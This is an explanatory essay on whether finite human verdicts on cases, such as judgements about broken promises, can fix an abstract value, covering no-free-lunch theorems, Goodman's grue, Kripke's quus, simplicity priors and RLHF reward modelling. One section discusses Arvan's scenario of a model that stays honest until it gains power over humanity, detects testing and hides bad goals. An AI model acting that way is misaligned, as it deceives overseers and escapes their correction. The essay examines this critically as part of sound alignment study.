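# Whether finite human judgements on concrete cases can specify abstract values

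## What would it mean for examples to specify a value?

To specify a value by examples is to convey a general standard, such as fairness or honesty, through verdicts on particular acts instead of through a definition. Parents do this with children, and courts that reason from precedent do something similar. Developers of AI systems now do it on a large scale because, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) note in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, people recognise acceptable behaviour far better than they can define it formally. But any set of verdicts is finite, while a standard is supposed to cover cases that nobody has thought of yet. Whether the verdicts fix the standard depends a good deal on what "fix" means.

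A *case* is a particular act or situation, real or imagined, described by its features. A *judgement* (machine-learning researchers say *label*) is a person's verdict on one case, or on which of two cases is better. A *value* is a general standard that sorts or ranks all cases, including those nobody has judged. An *ideal* is a value in its perfect form, which actual cases may only approach. Perhaps no friend has ever been perfectly loyal, though people compare friends for loyalty without much trouble. A *preference* is an ordering of options as better or worse, without reasons.

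A value is more than a preference because it includes reasons, and those reasons guide judgement in new cases. Suppose Ana is glad that her brother broke a promise. She may be glad because he saved someone from injury by breaking it, or because she dislikes the person he let down. She prefers the same outcome either way, but her judgement of the next broken promise may depend on which reason she had.

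Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes a similar distinction. He lists six things an AI system might follow: instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests, and values. He takes values to be, roughly, facts about what is good or bad and what people ought to promote. He adds that a system could in practice align only with somebody's *beliefs* about value. This applies to examples too, since a judgement is evidence of what the judge believes.

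### A broken promise

Someone breaks a promise. Was it right? Suppose that five yes/no features describe the case:

- breaking it prevented serious harm;
- no other way was open to what the promiser was trying to achieve;
- the promiser told the promisee beforehand;
- the promise was in writing;
- the promiser gained by breaking it.

Five yes-or-no features give 2^5 = 32 kinds of case, and a judge can call each kind right or wrong. The judge applies the rule "right if and only if it prevented serious harm and no other way was open", and a learner has to recover that rule. Under it, eight kinds are right and 24 are wrong. The other three features, notice, writing and gain, make no difference, but the learner does not know that at the start.

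This toy example makes the learner's task easier by assuming three things that don't hold for real values. It assumes that the verdict depends only on these five features, that the judge never makes mistakes, and that somebody has already worked out which harms are *serious*. Working that out looks like a value judgement itself.

### Four senses of "specify"

On the strictest reading, judgements specify a value when they *entail* it, meaning that no other standard is logically compatible with them. In the promise example, this takes all 32 verdicts. With 31, two rules still fit, and the number doubles with each further kind of case left unjudged. If a value applies to infinitely many possible cases, no finite list of verdicts can entail it.

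A weaker demand is that the judgements *single out* the value within a stated hypothesis class, meaning the set of rules that the learner is able to consider. Suppose the learner considers only rules of the form "right if and only if all of these features are present", for some selection from the five. There are 32 such rules (the same number as the kinds of case, as it happens), and three verdicts are enough to find the correct one:

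1. The breach prevented serious harm, no other way was open, and the other three features were absent: right. This eliminates every rule that requires notice, writing or gain.
2. Every feature was present except the prevention of harm: wrong. The rule must therefore require the prevention of harm.
3. Every feature was present except the lack of another way: wrong. The rule must require that too, and only the judge's rule survives.

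A slightly wider class also includes rules that require the *absence* of a feature. One such rule, "right if and only if the promiser gained nothing", fits the same three verdicts. The three judgements therefore specify the value for a learner using the narrower class but not for one using the wider class, and they don't show which class is better.

*Convergence* means that the learner's estimates approach one fixed rule as judgements accumulate, even if no finite number of judgements ever makes that rule certain. This is the natural sense to use when judges are noisy, because repeated questions can average out their errors. The rule the learner approaches may still be wrong. For example, a learner that can consider only rules about writing and gain, given verdicts spread evenly over the 32 kinds, will settle on "always wrong" and remain mistaken about a quarter of the kinds, however many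 verdicts it receives.

Finally, the judgements may fix the value *well enough for a given use*. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) argues that it is often unnecessary to identify a unique reward function (the numerical score that some AI systems try to maximise), because all the candidates that fit the data may lead to the same behaviour. The paper calls the amount of vagueness an application can bear its *ambiguity tolerance*. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a way to check this, which is to group all the reward functions a learner could end up with on the given data and see whether they differ in any way that affects the application. For an office assistant that deals only with written promises, two rules that disagree only about spoken promises are equivalent.

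These senses are easy to confuse, and arguments that seem to conflict often concern different ones. The counting argument, that many rules fit any incomplete set of verdicts, is correct about entailment. It does not refute the weaker claim that the verdicts single out one rule from a short list. Convergence theorems assume a class of rules and describe what happens in the limit, so they do not justify the choice of that class. Gabriel reports a difficulty that the computer scientists Ng and Russell called *degeneracy*: for any behaviour that people observe, a large set of reward functions would make that behaviour optimal. Observed behaviour therefore cannot single out one reward function from all possible ones. Whether this matters in practice is a question about adequacy, and depends on whether the rival functions make different acts optimal in the situations that will actually come up.

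### How AI systems learn from comparisons

The standard way to teach a language model from human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes three steps. Developers first train a model that can follow a user's questions. They then collect human preferences and use them to train a *reward model*, which gives any output a score. Finally, they adjust the language model so that its outputs score highly.

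In the usual set-up a rater sees a prompt with two responses and picks the better one. The Bradley-Terry model turns these picks into scores. It assumes that each option has a hidden strength, a positive number p, and that a judge prefers a to b with probability p(a) / (p(a) + p(b)). Write each strength as the exponential of a score r, divide top and bottom by exp(r(a)), and the result is

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

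Equal scores give a probability of 50%. If a leads by one point, the probability is about 73%, and if it leads by three, about 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the rater's choice. If the chosen response was two points ahead, the penalty is about 0.13. If it was two points behind, the penalty is about 2.13, and the scores change more.

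The formula uses only the differences between scores, so, as Lambert notes, adding the same constant to every score leaves every probability unchanged. This ambiguity does no harm when the task is to choose the better of two responses, but it matters in the promise example. Raters could compare broken promises two at a time until the order of all 32 kinds was certain, and the comparisons would still not show which kinds are right and which are wrong. A strict judge who thinks every breach is wrong, though some are worse than others, can give exactly the same answers as a lenient judge who excuses most of them.

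The reward model also has to generalise well beyond what raters have seen. Halpern and colleagues distinguish generalisation to new responses, to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to a wider population. The raters' choices are themselves imperfect evidence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that raters follow instructions and work under time pressure, that two reasonable raters may disagree, and that a rater may reward a confident answer even when it is wrong.

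That text still calls the Bradley-Terry objective the most common one for reward models, though other approaches are now in use too. By Lambert's account, RLHF is now one of several components in the later training of language models, alongside imitation of worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. *CDRRM* (2026) describes a shift in reward modelling towards models that write out their reasoning, some of them guided by rubrics, and *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes recent methods that make the criteria explicit in rubrics or checklists. Rubrics partly return to defining the value, since they put some of the standard into words, but someone still has to judge whether a given response meets it.

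### Preferences in place of values

In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) coded 94 alignment papers from 2016 to 2024 using thirteen questions, and found that 79% neither defined nor described what they meant by values. Preferences stood in for values in 82% of the papers, while 9% started from principles. About 90% treated values as measurable, and 87% used utility maximisation, which means choosing whatever has the highest expected score, as part of their method.

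There are two reasons to be cautious about these figures. The reviewers drew their sample from papers that cite four well-known works, three of which have human preferences or human feedback in the title, so we would expect a high share of preference-based methods. The papers were also hard to code consistently. The review reports overall agreement between annotators of around 85%, but the fifteen agreement rates in its table average closer to 70%. Annotators agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defines "value", which is only modestly better than chance when most of the answers are "no". The broad finding probably still holds, at least for the part of the field that grew up around RLHF.

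*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the substitution does damage because a preference is a *thin* notion, which orders two options without giving the reason. Without the reasons, the paper argues, nobody is likely to model how a person's preferences extend to new options in ways that the person would endorse. Even an enormous list of comparisons would give little or no guidance in a situation that is not on it. Values such as honesty and helpfulness are *thick* concepts, which describe and evaluate at once. To judge whether an act was helpful, one has to estimate what the other person was trying to achieve and then ask whether the act brought them closer to it.

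Promises give them a technical example. A standard reward function scores a course of events by adding up the rewards for each step, and each reward depends only on the state of the world and the action at that moment. Whether an act breaks a promise depends on what someone said earlier. The sum cannot reflect that unless an engineer has included the relevant history in the description of the present state. The five hand-written features above include this history, which is another way the toy example makes the learner look more capable than it is.

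Reasons matter here because the stock of judgements is finite. If we knew someone's preference ordering over every case that could ever arise, we would not need their reasons to predict their judgements. The objection therefore does not show that comparisons are the wrong kind of evidence, because a learner that recovered the reasons from comparisons would escape it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues partly grant this. They see considerable merit in treating concepts such as helpfulness as inputs to a reward function, but they object that a single score assumes people can always trade one value off against another, and sometimes people cannot. In their alternative model of human choice, people first evaluate the options under each concept separately, then weigh the results against one another where possible, and only then decide. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that decisions alone carry enough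 information to teach the concepts, and suggest that language models may pick up much of the missing meaning from human text.

Gabriel worries instead about the authority of preferences. People prefer things that harm them, some preferences are malicious, and people who have had little come to want less. Knowing someone's reasons would not solve this, because the reasons can also be bad. He also points out that observed choices are informative only about situations people actually face, so they provide little evidence about emergencies, which are rare but morally important. Breaking a promise to prevent serious harm is one such case. In his view, training on examples of good conduct does not avoid the problem of authority either, since someone still has to decide whose conduct counts as good.

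### Ambitious value learning

How much of this a developer can accept depends on what the learned standard is for. The most demanding purpose is *ambitious value learning*, which aims to learn a standard good enough to optimise without limit. *What is ambitious value learning?* describes it as using human behaviour to learn an explicit utility function, a score for possible courses of events, that captures what humans care about. A system that maximised this function could do better than humans, whereas one that imitated them could at best match them.

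Examples that specify a value well enough for ordinary use may not do so under unlimited optimisation. Suppose a learner misjudges one of the 32 kinds of broken promise, and scores breaking a written promise for gain as right even when it prevents no harm. A system that only comments on promises people have already broken will make this mistake now and then, but a system that searches for the highest-scoring plan may choose plans that bring such cases about. Halpern and colleagues describe a milder version in ordinary RLHF, where a small gap between two responses' scores can shift a large amount of probability from one to the other when developers strengthen the optimisation.

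*What is ambitious value learning?* deliberately sets finiteness aside. It allows unlimited computing power and data, even placing people in simulated worlds with false memories to see what they would do, and asks whether the utility function would be well defined even then. A commenter objected that different life experiences would make someone a different person with different values, so the extra data would be about a different standard. The author conceded that, for anyone who accepts this objection, the project of finding the true human utility function is doomed, by this method or any other. That seems right, and it means that more judgements help only while the judge remains the same person in the relevant respects.

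The modest alternative is *narrow* value learning. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning* contrasts a system that could carry on pursuing human goals if humanity disappeared tomorrow with one that learns that its user wants an appointment on Tuesday without inconveniencing anyone. The ambitious system would need judgements on radically unfamiliar questions, such as which kinds of creature to care about, and according to the essay there may be no unified "what I want" in many such cases. The narrow system can keep asking its users about new cases as circumstances change, so, in the terms used above, the judgements it has need only be adequate for the cases at hand.

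The same essay questions whether this is enough, because a sufficiently clever machine could make much better long-term plans than any human could, and people will eventually want to use them. It suggests that narrow learning may still go further than it first appears, since a system could learn a goal such as leaving its users in effective control, and could help them think through the larger questions for themselves. Examples would then have to teach fewer concepts, but they would still have to teach the machine what "effective control" means, well enough to hold up in situations that none of the examples covered.

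## Why do finitely many examples leave the rule open?

Suppose the judge in the promise example has given verdicts on 20 of the 32 kinds of broken promise. The verdicts cover all 16 kinds in which the promise was spoken, and four in which it was written and another way was open. That leaves twelve kinds without a verdict, all breaches of written promises. Each unjudged kind doubles the number of rules that fit the verdicts, so 2^12 = 4,096 complete ways of sorting the cases remain. Each of the twelve kinds is right in 2,048 of those sortings and wrong in the other 2,048.

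The verdicts leave only about one in a million of the original 2^32 (about 4.3 billion) sortings, but the remaining sortings split evenly on every case the judge has not reached, just as the full set did. A learner that treats them all as equally likely will therefore put the chance that a new case is right at 50%, the same as before the first verdict. After eleven more verdicts, it would still put the chance for the last case at 50%.

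Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general formula in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. Suppose there are n possible cases and k possible labels, and m of the cases have already been labelled. Then k^(n−m) rules fit the existing labels. For any unlabelled case and any label, k^(n−m−1) of these rules give the case that label. This is 1/k of the rules that fit, however large m is.

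### No free lunch

This count is the core of the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer set out in the early 1990s. Averaged over all possible rules, every learner does exactly as well as guessing on cases it has not seen. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates this with bowls of oatmeal. Three yes/no features (temperature, colour and smell) give eight kinds of bowl, and the learner knows whether six of them are tasty. The other two can be labelled in four ways. Whatever the learner predicts for them, it is entirely right under one labelling, half right under two, and entirely wrong under one. With twelve unjudged promises, any set of predictions is perfect under one of the 4,096 sortings, completely wrong under another, and exactly half right under 924, and the average score is six out of twelve.

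A learner that finds a pattern in the 20 verdicts and continues it is exactly as accurate, averaged over the 4,096 sortings, as one that reverses all those predictions. Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald think this interpretation depends on an assumption nobody has justified. The average gives every sorting equal weight, which treats the verdicts on different kinds of case as unconnected, like separate coin tosses. This assumes from the start that learning is impossible.

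They draw a narrower lesson from the theorems, that a learner that takes in only data must have an inductive bias, meaning something that makes it favour one rule that fits the data over another. Many standard methods explicitly require a second input from the user, a hypothesis class, and if that class is well chosen, a few verdicts can narrow down the rule considerably. Such a method can be better than its rivals relative to the chosen class, even though the theorems rule out a method that is better for every possible rule.

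Experience can refine a learner's bias but cannot supply the first one. Suppose a learner already knows the complete rules for lying, theft and gossip, and harm matters in all of them. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same count applies if we treat each topic as a case and each complete rule as its label. Full knowledge of the earlier topics is therefore compatible with every one of the 4.3 billion rules for promises, even though it seems reasonable to expect harm to matter there too. The researchers make the same point about evolution with an imaginary population of creatures, each wired to compute some function. The creatures face a test each day, and only those that answer correctly survive. If the first generation contains every possible function in equal numbers, the survivors of the first three days do no better than chance on the fourth.

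### Grue

There is an obvious reply to all this, which is that most of the 4,096 sortings are a jumble, and a sensible learner simply continues the pattern in the verdicts. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman had already made trouble for that reply in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). His argument goes like this:

1. Pick a future date, say the start of 2030. Call a thing *grue* if somebody examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue.
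2. Every emerald that anyone has examined so far is green, and so every one of them is also grue.
3. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" therefore have the same perfect record, based on the same stones.
4. Yet they disagree about an emerald that somebody first digs up in 2031. By the first it will be green, and by the second, blue.

Goodman argued that whether the definition of a colour word mentions a date depends on which words a speaker starts with. This was his reply to the objection most people want to make, that "grue" is artificial because its definition mentions a date. He defined a partner term, *bleen*, which covers blue things examined before 2030 and green things not examined before then. People who had grown up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to mention the date to define "green", as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen".

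The promise example has its own version, with writing in place of the date. Call a breach *preventish* if the promise was spoken and breaking it prevented serious harm, or if the promise was written and breaking it did *not* prevent serious harm. Now compare two rules:

- right if and only if the breach prevented serious harm and no other way was open;
- right if and only if the breach was preventish and no other way was open.

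Both rules fit all 20 verdicts. They are identical for spoken promises, and the four written cases with a verdict all had another way open, which makes them wrong under either rule. The rules disagree about eight of the twelve remaining kinds of case. Their definitions are also symmetrical, since a learner that started with "preventish" would have to define prevention as "preventish if the promise was spoken, and otherwise not preventish".

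The counting argument shows only that deviant rules exist. Goodman adds that the verdicts support some of these rules in the same way as the normal one, by supplying instances and no counterexamples. To continue the pattern, a learner must already have decided which features make two cases alike.

Goodman's own solution was *entrenchment*. People have long used "green" in successful predictions and have never used "grue", so "green" is the word to use in new predictions. This looks weak as a theory of emeralds, whose colour does not depend on anybody's vocabulary. It is more promising for predicting the verdicts of a person who thinks in the entrenched vocabulary, because that vocabulary helps produce the verdicts.

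### Quus

Goodman's puzzle is about evidence. The emeralds of 2031 will have some colour, and the difficulty is predicting it. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Saul Kripke raised the more radical doubt that there may be no fact about which rule a person is following.

Suppose you have never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you say 125. A sceptic replies that you should have said 5, because by "plus" you have always meant *quus*, a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. The sceptic accepts that the ordinary sum is 125, but asks what fact about you, before the question, made it true that you meant plus and not quus. Kripke considers several candidates for this fact.

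*Past use* will not do, because every sum you have done fits both functions.

Appealing to a further rule raises the same problem. If you say you add two numbers by counting out two heaps, pushing them together and counting the result, you have applied "count" only finitely often too. The sceptic can therefore say that you meant *quount*, which matches counting except when one of the combined heaps had 57 or more items. Any rule you offer for interpreting "count" will need interpreting in turn, and the regress has no natural stopping point.

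Kripke has two main objections to the proposal that what you meant consists in your *dispositions*, such as the fact that you would have said 125 if asked. First, dispositions are finite as well, because some numbers are too long for anyone to take in before dying. Second, people are disposed to make mistakes. If meaning were just whatever you are disposed to answer, your habitual slips in carrying digits would be correct applications of some odd function that you meant. To call them slips, one must already know which function you meant. A more general worry is that a disposition concerns what you *will* say, whereas a meaning is supposed to determine what you *should* say.

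Kripke's sceptic denies that there is any fact about whether someone means plus or some other function. Simplicity can help us choose between hypotheses about a fact, but if there is no such fact, the greater simplicity of plus does not answer the sceptic.

If the argument works, it affects the target of value learning as well as the learner. A learner with a complete record of the promise judge's life and a complete scan of her brain would still face the question of what made it true that by "right" she meant the ordinary rule rather than the preventish one. She would probably give the ordinary verdict on a written promise if someone asked. But she would also give some verdicts because she is tired or dislikes the promiser, and a list of her dispositions would not show that those verdicts are errors.

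In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2025) concludes from David Hume's gap between "is" and "ought" that behavioural data cannot entail normative conclusions. This problem is related to the one the counting argument exposes, but different from it. If the judge gave all 32 verdicts, no case would be left undecided, but a full table of what she approves of still would not entail that those acts are right.

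### Does this make alignment impossible?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that considerations of this kind rule out reliable alignment altogether. He argues for this in "'Interpretability' and 'alignment' are fool's errands", a paper in the journal *AI & Society*, which Smart and colleagues cite as a more fundamental criticism of alignment than their own complaint about preferences. Arvan's argument concerns a later stage than the one discussed so far. Here the developers are the learners, and they are trying to work out from a model's behaviour which rule *it* has acquired. The structure is much the same:

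1. Language models are so complex that researchers have to interpret what a model has learned largely from observations of its outputs and its internal activity.
2. Those observations are finite and cover a tiny part of the situations the model could meet.
3. For every aligned function that fits the observations, infinitely many misaligned functions fit them too, because they agree with it up to some time or condition and then depart from it.
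4. So no amount of evidence can show that the model has learned the aligned one, and misalignment is always far more probable than alignment.

Arvan (2025), in Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, gives an example very like grue. A model might have learned the rule "tell humans the truth", or it might have learned to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at the very start of 2026, and to lie from then on. All the data up to that moment fit both rules. The date has since passed, which eliminates the second rule, but the same rule with 2027 in place of 2026 fits everything seen so far.

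The third step is correct, but the last part of the fourth does not follow from it, because a larger set of rules need not have a larger total probability. For example, if the honest rule has a probability of 0.9 and its infinitely many rivals have probabilities of 0.05, 0.025, 0.0125 and so on, the rivals' total probability is only 0.1. Inferring that the rivals are more probable because there are more of them requires something like the equal weighting that Sterkenburg and Grünwald criticise in the no-free-lunch theorems.

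The argument may also prove too much. A question posted on the forum LessWrong, *Do infinite alternatives make AI alignment impossible?*, points out that everything we have observed about gravity fits a theory on which it stops next year, and another on which it stops the year after. Nobody concludes from this that gravity will probably fail. Similarly, a friend's thirty years of honesty fit the rule "honest until next Tuesday". *Counting Arguments and AI* raises a similar objection to counting arguments, which would seem to imply that a phone's autocorrect should fail, although it plainly works better than chance.

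The LessWrong question and Arvan's article give different reasons for thinking that AI is a special case. According to the LessWrong question, we may safely prefer simple explanations of nature but not of language models, because a learning algorithm can have complicated, unintended effects on later behaviour. Arvan writes that models can tell when somebody is testing them and learn to reason strategically, and that the best strategy for a system with bad goals is to hide them until it has power. No safety test has put a model in a position of real power over humanity, so we have no observations of how models behave in the situation where observations would matter most.

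Both answers are serious, but they differ from the original argument. They give empirical reasons to think that one kind of deviant rule is more likely in a language model than in a falling stone, and evidence could strengthen or weaken those reasons. The original argument is a proof based only on the number of functions that fit the examples. Such evidence can't affect it, because it treats every deviant rule alike.

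Arvan also doesn't apply the argument evenly to people. He grants that humans are "adequately aligned" with one another, credits this to police, military and social practices that deter bad behaviour, and recommends the same for AI. But "responds to deterrence" and "responds to deterrence until 2027" also fit the same data about people. If we can trust deterrence because it has worked before, we must be relying on some inductive bias, and Arvan would need to explain why we can't rely on a similar one for models.

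A commenter on the LessWrong question denies that testing is the only source of evidence. In 1994 Intel spent 475 million dollars replacing processors with a fault in their division circuit. Nobody could test every pair of numbers in a lifetime, so the company turned to *formal verification*, in which engineers prove mathematically that a design meets its specification. The Intel case shows that we can know how a device will behave in untested cases, but the engineers had an exact specification of division to check the design against. We have no such specification for rightness or honesty, and the examples of human judgement were supposed to take its place.

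*You Are What You Eat* (2025), a position paper on training data, accepts much of Arvan's concern. It holds that because models can generalise differently, standard testing and evaluation cannot provide assurance that widely deployed, generally intelligent systems are safe. But it treats this as a reason to research how the structure of the data shapes the structure inside the model, and how both shape generalisation. If that research succeeded, it would give developers the grounds they need, and cannot get from test results alone, for expecting a model to learn some of the rules that fit the examples and not others.

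### Simplicity as a tie-breaker

The most popular way to choose among fitting rules is to take the simplest. The best-known mathematical form of this idea is *Solomonoff induction*, which considers every computer program that could have produced the data and roughly halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can carry this out exactly, so it serves as an ideal. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) uses the same theory to argue that one universal bias can succeed in all the interesting domains, because interesting problems have some structure that allows a shorter description. Most of the 4,096 sortings have little such structure, so a learner with this bias gives them little weight.

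Simplicity, though, depends on the language of description. In the original vocabulary, the judge's rule has two conditions (serious harm prevented, no other way open), while the preventish rule needs a clause about writing. In a vocabulary that has "preventish" as a basic word, the judge's rule is the longer one. Ebtekar and colleagues note that one can present any initial preferences among hypotheses as a preference for short descriptions by assigning the shortest codes to the favourites. For example, a hypothesis with probability 1/8 gets a three-bit code, and one with probability 1/1,024 gets a ten-bit code.

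They also give a small numerical example using the numbers 0 to 18, which wrap round at 19 as a clock does at 12. A function takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Asked where it takes 0, nearly everyone says 0, guessing that the function is f(x) = x. But f(x) = x + (x−4)(x−8)(x−11) fits just as well and takes 0 to 9. Preferring a small family of functions, on the grounds that a large one can fit almost anything, does not rule out this cubic. There are 361 straight lines, but there are also 361 cubics with the same two leading coefficients as this one. That family of cubics seems contrived only to somebody who already finds straight lines more natural.

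Defenders of simplicity reply that the choice of language matters less as data accumulate. A program for translating one language into another has a fixed length, so switching languages changes the length of any description by at most a constant. This is true, but it helps much less with a finite stock of judgements than when the data never run out. Ebtekar and colleagues observe that a universal prior of Solomonoff's kind can assign any probability distribution to sequences of a given finite length. Whether there are 20 verdicts or 20 million, some language therefore gives the deviant rule the higher probability.

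Researchers still dispute whether learning theory gives any independent support for preferring simpler hypotheses. The philosopher Daniel Herrmann has argued that it does not, because equally efficient "Anti-Occam" algorithms can be built that favour the most complex hypotheses. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, reply that his analysis omits key elements of the theory, and that such algorithms are impossible once those elements are included. Even if they are right, the length of a description depends on the language it is written in, so a preference for short descriptions would not by itself exclude "preventish".

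Ebtekar and colleagues replace absolute simplicity with *accessibility*. Something is more accessible the shorter a pointer to it can be, given all the information one already has. The full text of *Hamlet* is long, but the words "text of *Hamlet*" are enough to point to it for somebody with a copy on the shelf. Ebtekar and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff learner with all the available information can do worse than a rival only to the extent that the rival has extra information about the answers built in.

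This fits human values fairly well. A system trained on a lot of human writing has seen many uses of "prevented serious harm" and none of "preventish", so the normal rule is much more accessible to it. The idea is a mathematical version of Goodman's entrenchment and has a similar limitation. It helps a learner make the best use of what it has, but doesn't guarantee that the judge's actual standard is easily accessible.

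### Naturalness

David Lewis, an American metaphysician, wanted a firmer basis than vocabulary for distinguishing between properties. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he accepted that in an undemanding sense any collection of things has a property, but he called only a small minority of properties *natural*. Things that share a natural property really resemble one another, and natural properties explain how things behave. Electric charge is a good candidate, but grue is a bad one because being grue does not make a green stone from this century resemble a blue one from the next.

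Lewis used naturalness to answer Kripke's sceptic. On his view, a word means whatever best combines fit with how people use the word and naturalness, which he called *eligibility*. Plus and quus fit past use equally well, but plus is more natural, so it is what people mean, even if nothing in their heads singles it out. Kripke considered only facts about the speaker as candidates for what fixes meaning, and Lewis adds a fact about the world.

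One can see this as the simplicity reply with a privileged language. Properties that are not perfectly natural are more natural the shorter their definitions in terms of the perfectly natural ones. The length of a definition depends on which words are basic, and on this view the world determines which words those are. This requires a strong metaphysical claim, which Goodman did not hold, that some properties are objectively special.

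Even if Lewis is right, a learner benefits only if its own bias happens to favour the natural properties, and it cannot check this from the labels alone, because they fit unnatural properties too. Lewis explains how there can be a fact about what the judge meant, but his explanation does not settle whether anyone will find it. It is also far from obvious that "right" or "serious harm" stands for a natural property in the way "charge" may.

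### Shared practice

In his *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a pupil who has learned to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. Past 1,000, the pupil writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012, and when the teacher protests, insists that this is going on in the same way. More explanations may not help, since the pupil can misunderstand each new one too. Wittgenstein's response was that people can grasp a rule without interpreting it, and that this grasp shows in what they go on to do. The regress of explanations starts from the mistaken assumption that a person must interpret a rule before following it. Following a rule is a practice that people learn through training and correction, and it works because people with similar training mostly go on in similar ways.

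Kripke read this as a "sceptical solution". It concedes that no fact about an isolated individual makes it true that she means plus, and instead describes the conditions under which a community accepts her as meaning it. Other readers deny that Wittgenstein conceded so much. Both readings appeal to agreement in practice where the sceptic demanded a private fact.

The philosophers José Antonio Pérez-Escobar and Deniz Sarikaya apply these ideas to AI alignment. They argue that people already have an alignment problem with one another, which they manage because they share psychological traits, social groups and a culture. Machines lack this common background, and programmers often try to make up for it by adding exceptions. For example, a machine told to store oranges as efficiently as possible may squash them. If the programmers then forbid squashing, the machine moves on to its next plan,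 which may be just as unwelcome. Longer instructions do not solve this, because people also differ over how to interpret them.

They suggest three ways to teach the practice instead. A machine could observe people who understand each other giving and carrying out commands in many contexts. Trainers could tell it only whether they found its conduct satisfactory, while it records their verdicts and their psychological, social and cultural traits. Or developers could build different systems for groups with different backgrounds.

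The second proposal makes the counting problem worse. Adding one yes/no fact about the judge to the five features of a broken promise doubles the number of kinds from 32 to 64, which raises the number of possible sortings from 2^32 to 2^64. If such training works, the machine must have acquired the right bias, meaning that it has come to treat the same cases as similar that people do. Wittgenstein's account of people is much the same. Examples are enough for a child because the child already tends to go on from the examples as others do.

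Pérez-Escobar and Sarikaya accept that none of this covers situations nobody has foreseen. Suppose a chess player with one minute to move accidentally knocks over some pieces and sets them up again. Neither the tournament rules nor earlier practice settles whether that time counts. On their view, no standard yet exists by which an answer could misapply the rule, so the rule itself is open, which it is not when a learner merely doesn't know an established practice. They add that people can reassess such a situation and improvise, but that machines cannot, because they process symbols deterministically. This contrast is doubtful, since a deterministic procedure can respond to context as finely as its design allows, and current language models handle many requests that nobody anticipated.

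### What a suitable bias can do

Labels alone never entail a rule for the cases they leave out, and neither Lewis nor Wittgenstein suggests otherwise. But a learner can still find the judge's rule from the 20 verdicts if, among all the rules that fit, it prefers the one that depends on the fewest of the five original features. Among spoken promises, the verdict changes with whether harm is prevented and whether there is another way, so every fitting rule has to use both features. Only one fitting rule uses no others, and it is the judge's, so the learner gets all twelve unjudged kinds right.

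Suppose a second learner has the same verdicts and the same preference for few features, but has "preventish" in its vocabulary in place of the prevention of harm. It will settle on the preventish rule and get eight of the twelve wrong. The 20 verdicts contain no evidence of this mistake. One verdict on a written promise where no other way was open would reveal it, but some other deviant rule would fit the enlarged set.

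*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), a later account by Wolpert, expresses the general point as a formula. For every possible rule, the formula multiplies the rule's actual probability given the labels by the weight the learner puts on it, then adds up the products. The sum measures how well the learner matches the world, which determines how well it will generalise. When the labels come from a human judge, a good match requires a learner that starts with something close to the judge's own sense of which cases are alike.

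## When do judgements converge on a single preference?

The judge's 20 verdicts were consistent with 4,096 rules because the learner considered every possible way of sorting the cases. Suppose it considers only *conjunctions*, rules under which a breach is right if and only if it meets every condition on a list. For each of the five features, a rule can require it to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it, which gives 3^5 = 243 candidates. *Formal Models of Active Learning from Contrastive Examples* (2025) defines the class this way. The class includes the empty list, under which every breach is right, and excludes lists that contradict themselves, so no candidate makes every breach wrong.

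Four well-chosen verdicts are enough to find the judge's rule, "right if and only if it prevented serious harm and no other way was open". The cases below list the features in this order: harm prevented, no other way, notice, writing, gain.

1. *Yes, yes, no, no, no* is right. The rule therefore cannot require the absence of either of the first two features or the presence of any of the last three. Each feature has two possible parts left, so 2^5 = 32 candidates remain.
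2. *Yes, yes, yes, yes, yes* is right. The rule cannot require the absence of anything, so it must ignore notice, writing and gain. It may require both of the first two features, either one, or neither, which leaves four candidates.
3. *No, yes, yes, yes, yes* is wrong. Only the failure to prevent harm can explain this verdict, so the rule requires the prevention of harm. Two candidates remain.
4. *Yes, no, yes, yes, yes* is wrong. The rule must also require that no other way was open, and only the judge's rule is left.

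Three cases would not be enough. Goldman and Kearns (1992), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, prove that if r of the n features matter to a conjunction, the smallest set of cases that singles it out has min(r + 2, n + 1) members. Here r = 2 and n = 5, so the minimum is four. To show that a feature is irrelevant, a teacher has to give examples of right breaches both with and without it, which takes two cases. Each wrong case can establish at most one requirement, so the two requirements take two more.

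Verdicts of "right" rule out most of the candidates. As *Monotonic Learning in the PAC Framework* (2025) points out, a verdict of "right" rules out one possible requirement for every feature, while a verdict of "wrong" leaves open which feature was at fault. A first verdict of "right" cuts the 243 candidates to 32, whatever the case, but a first verdict of "wrong" leaves 211. Three-quarters of the kinds of case are wrong under the judge's rule, so a learner that draws cases at random, with repeats allowed, needs about 17 verdicts on average to narrow the candidates to one rule.

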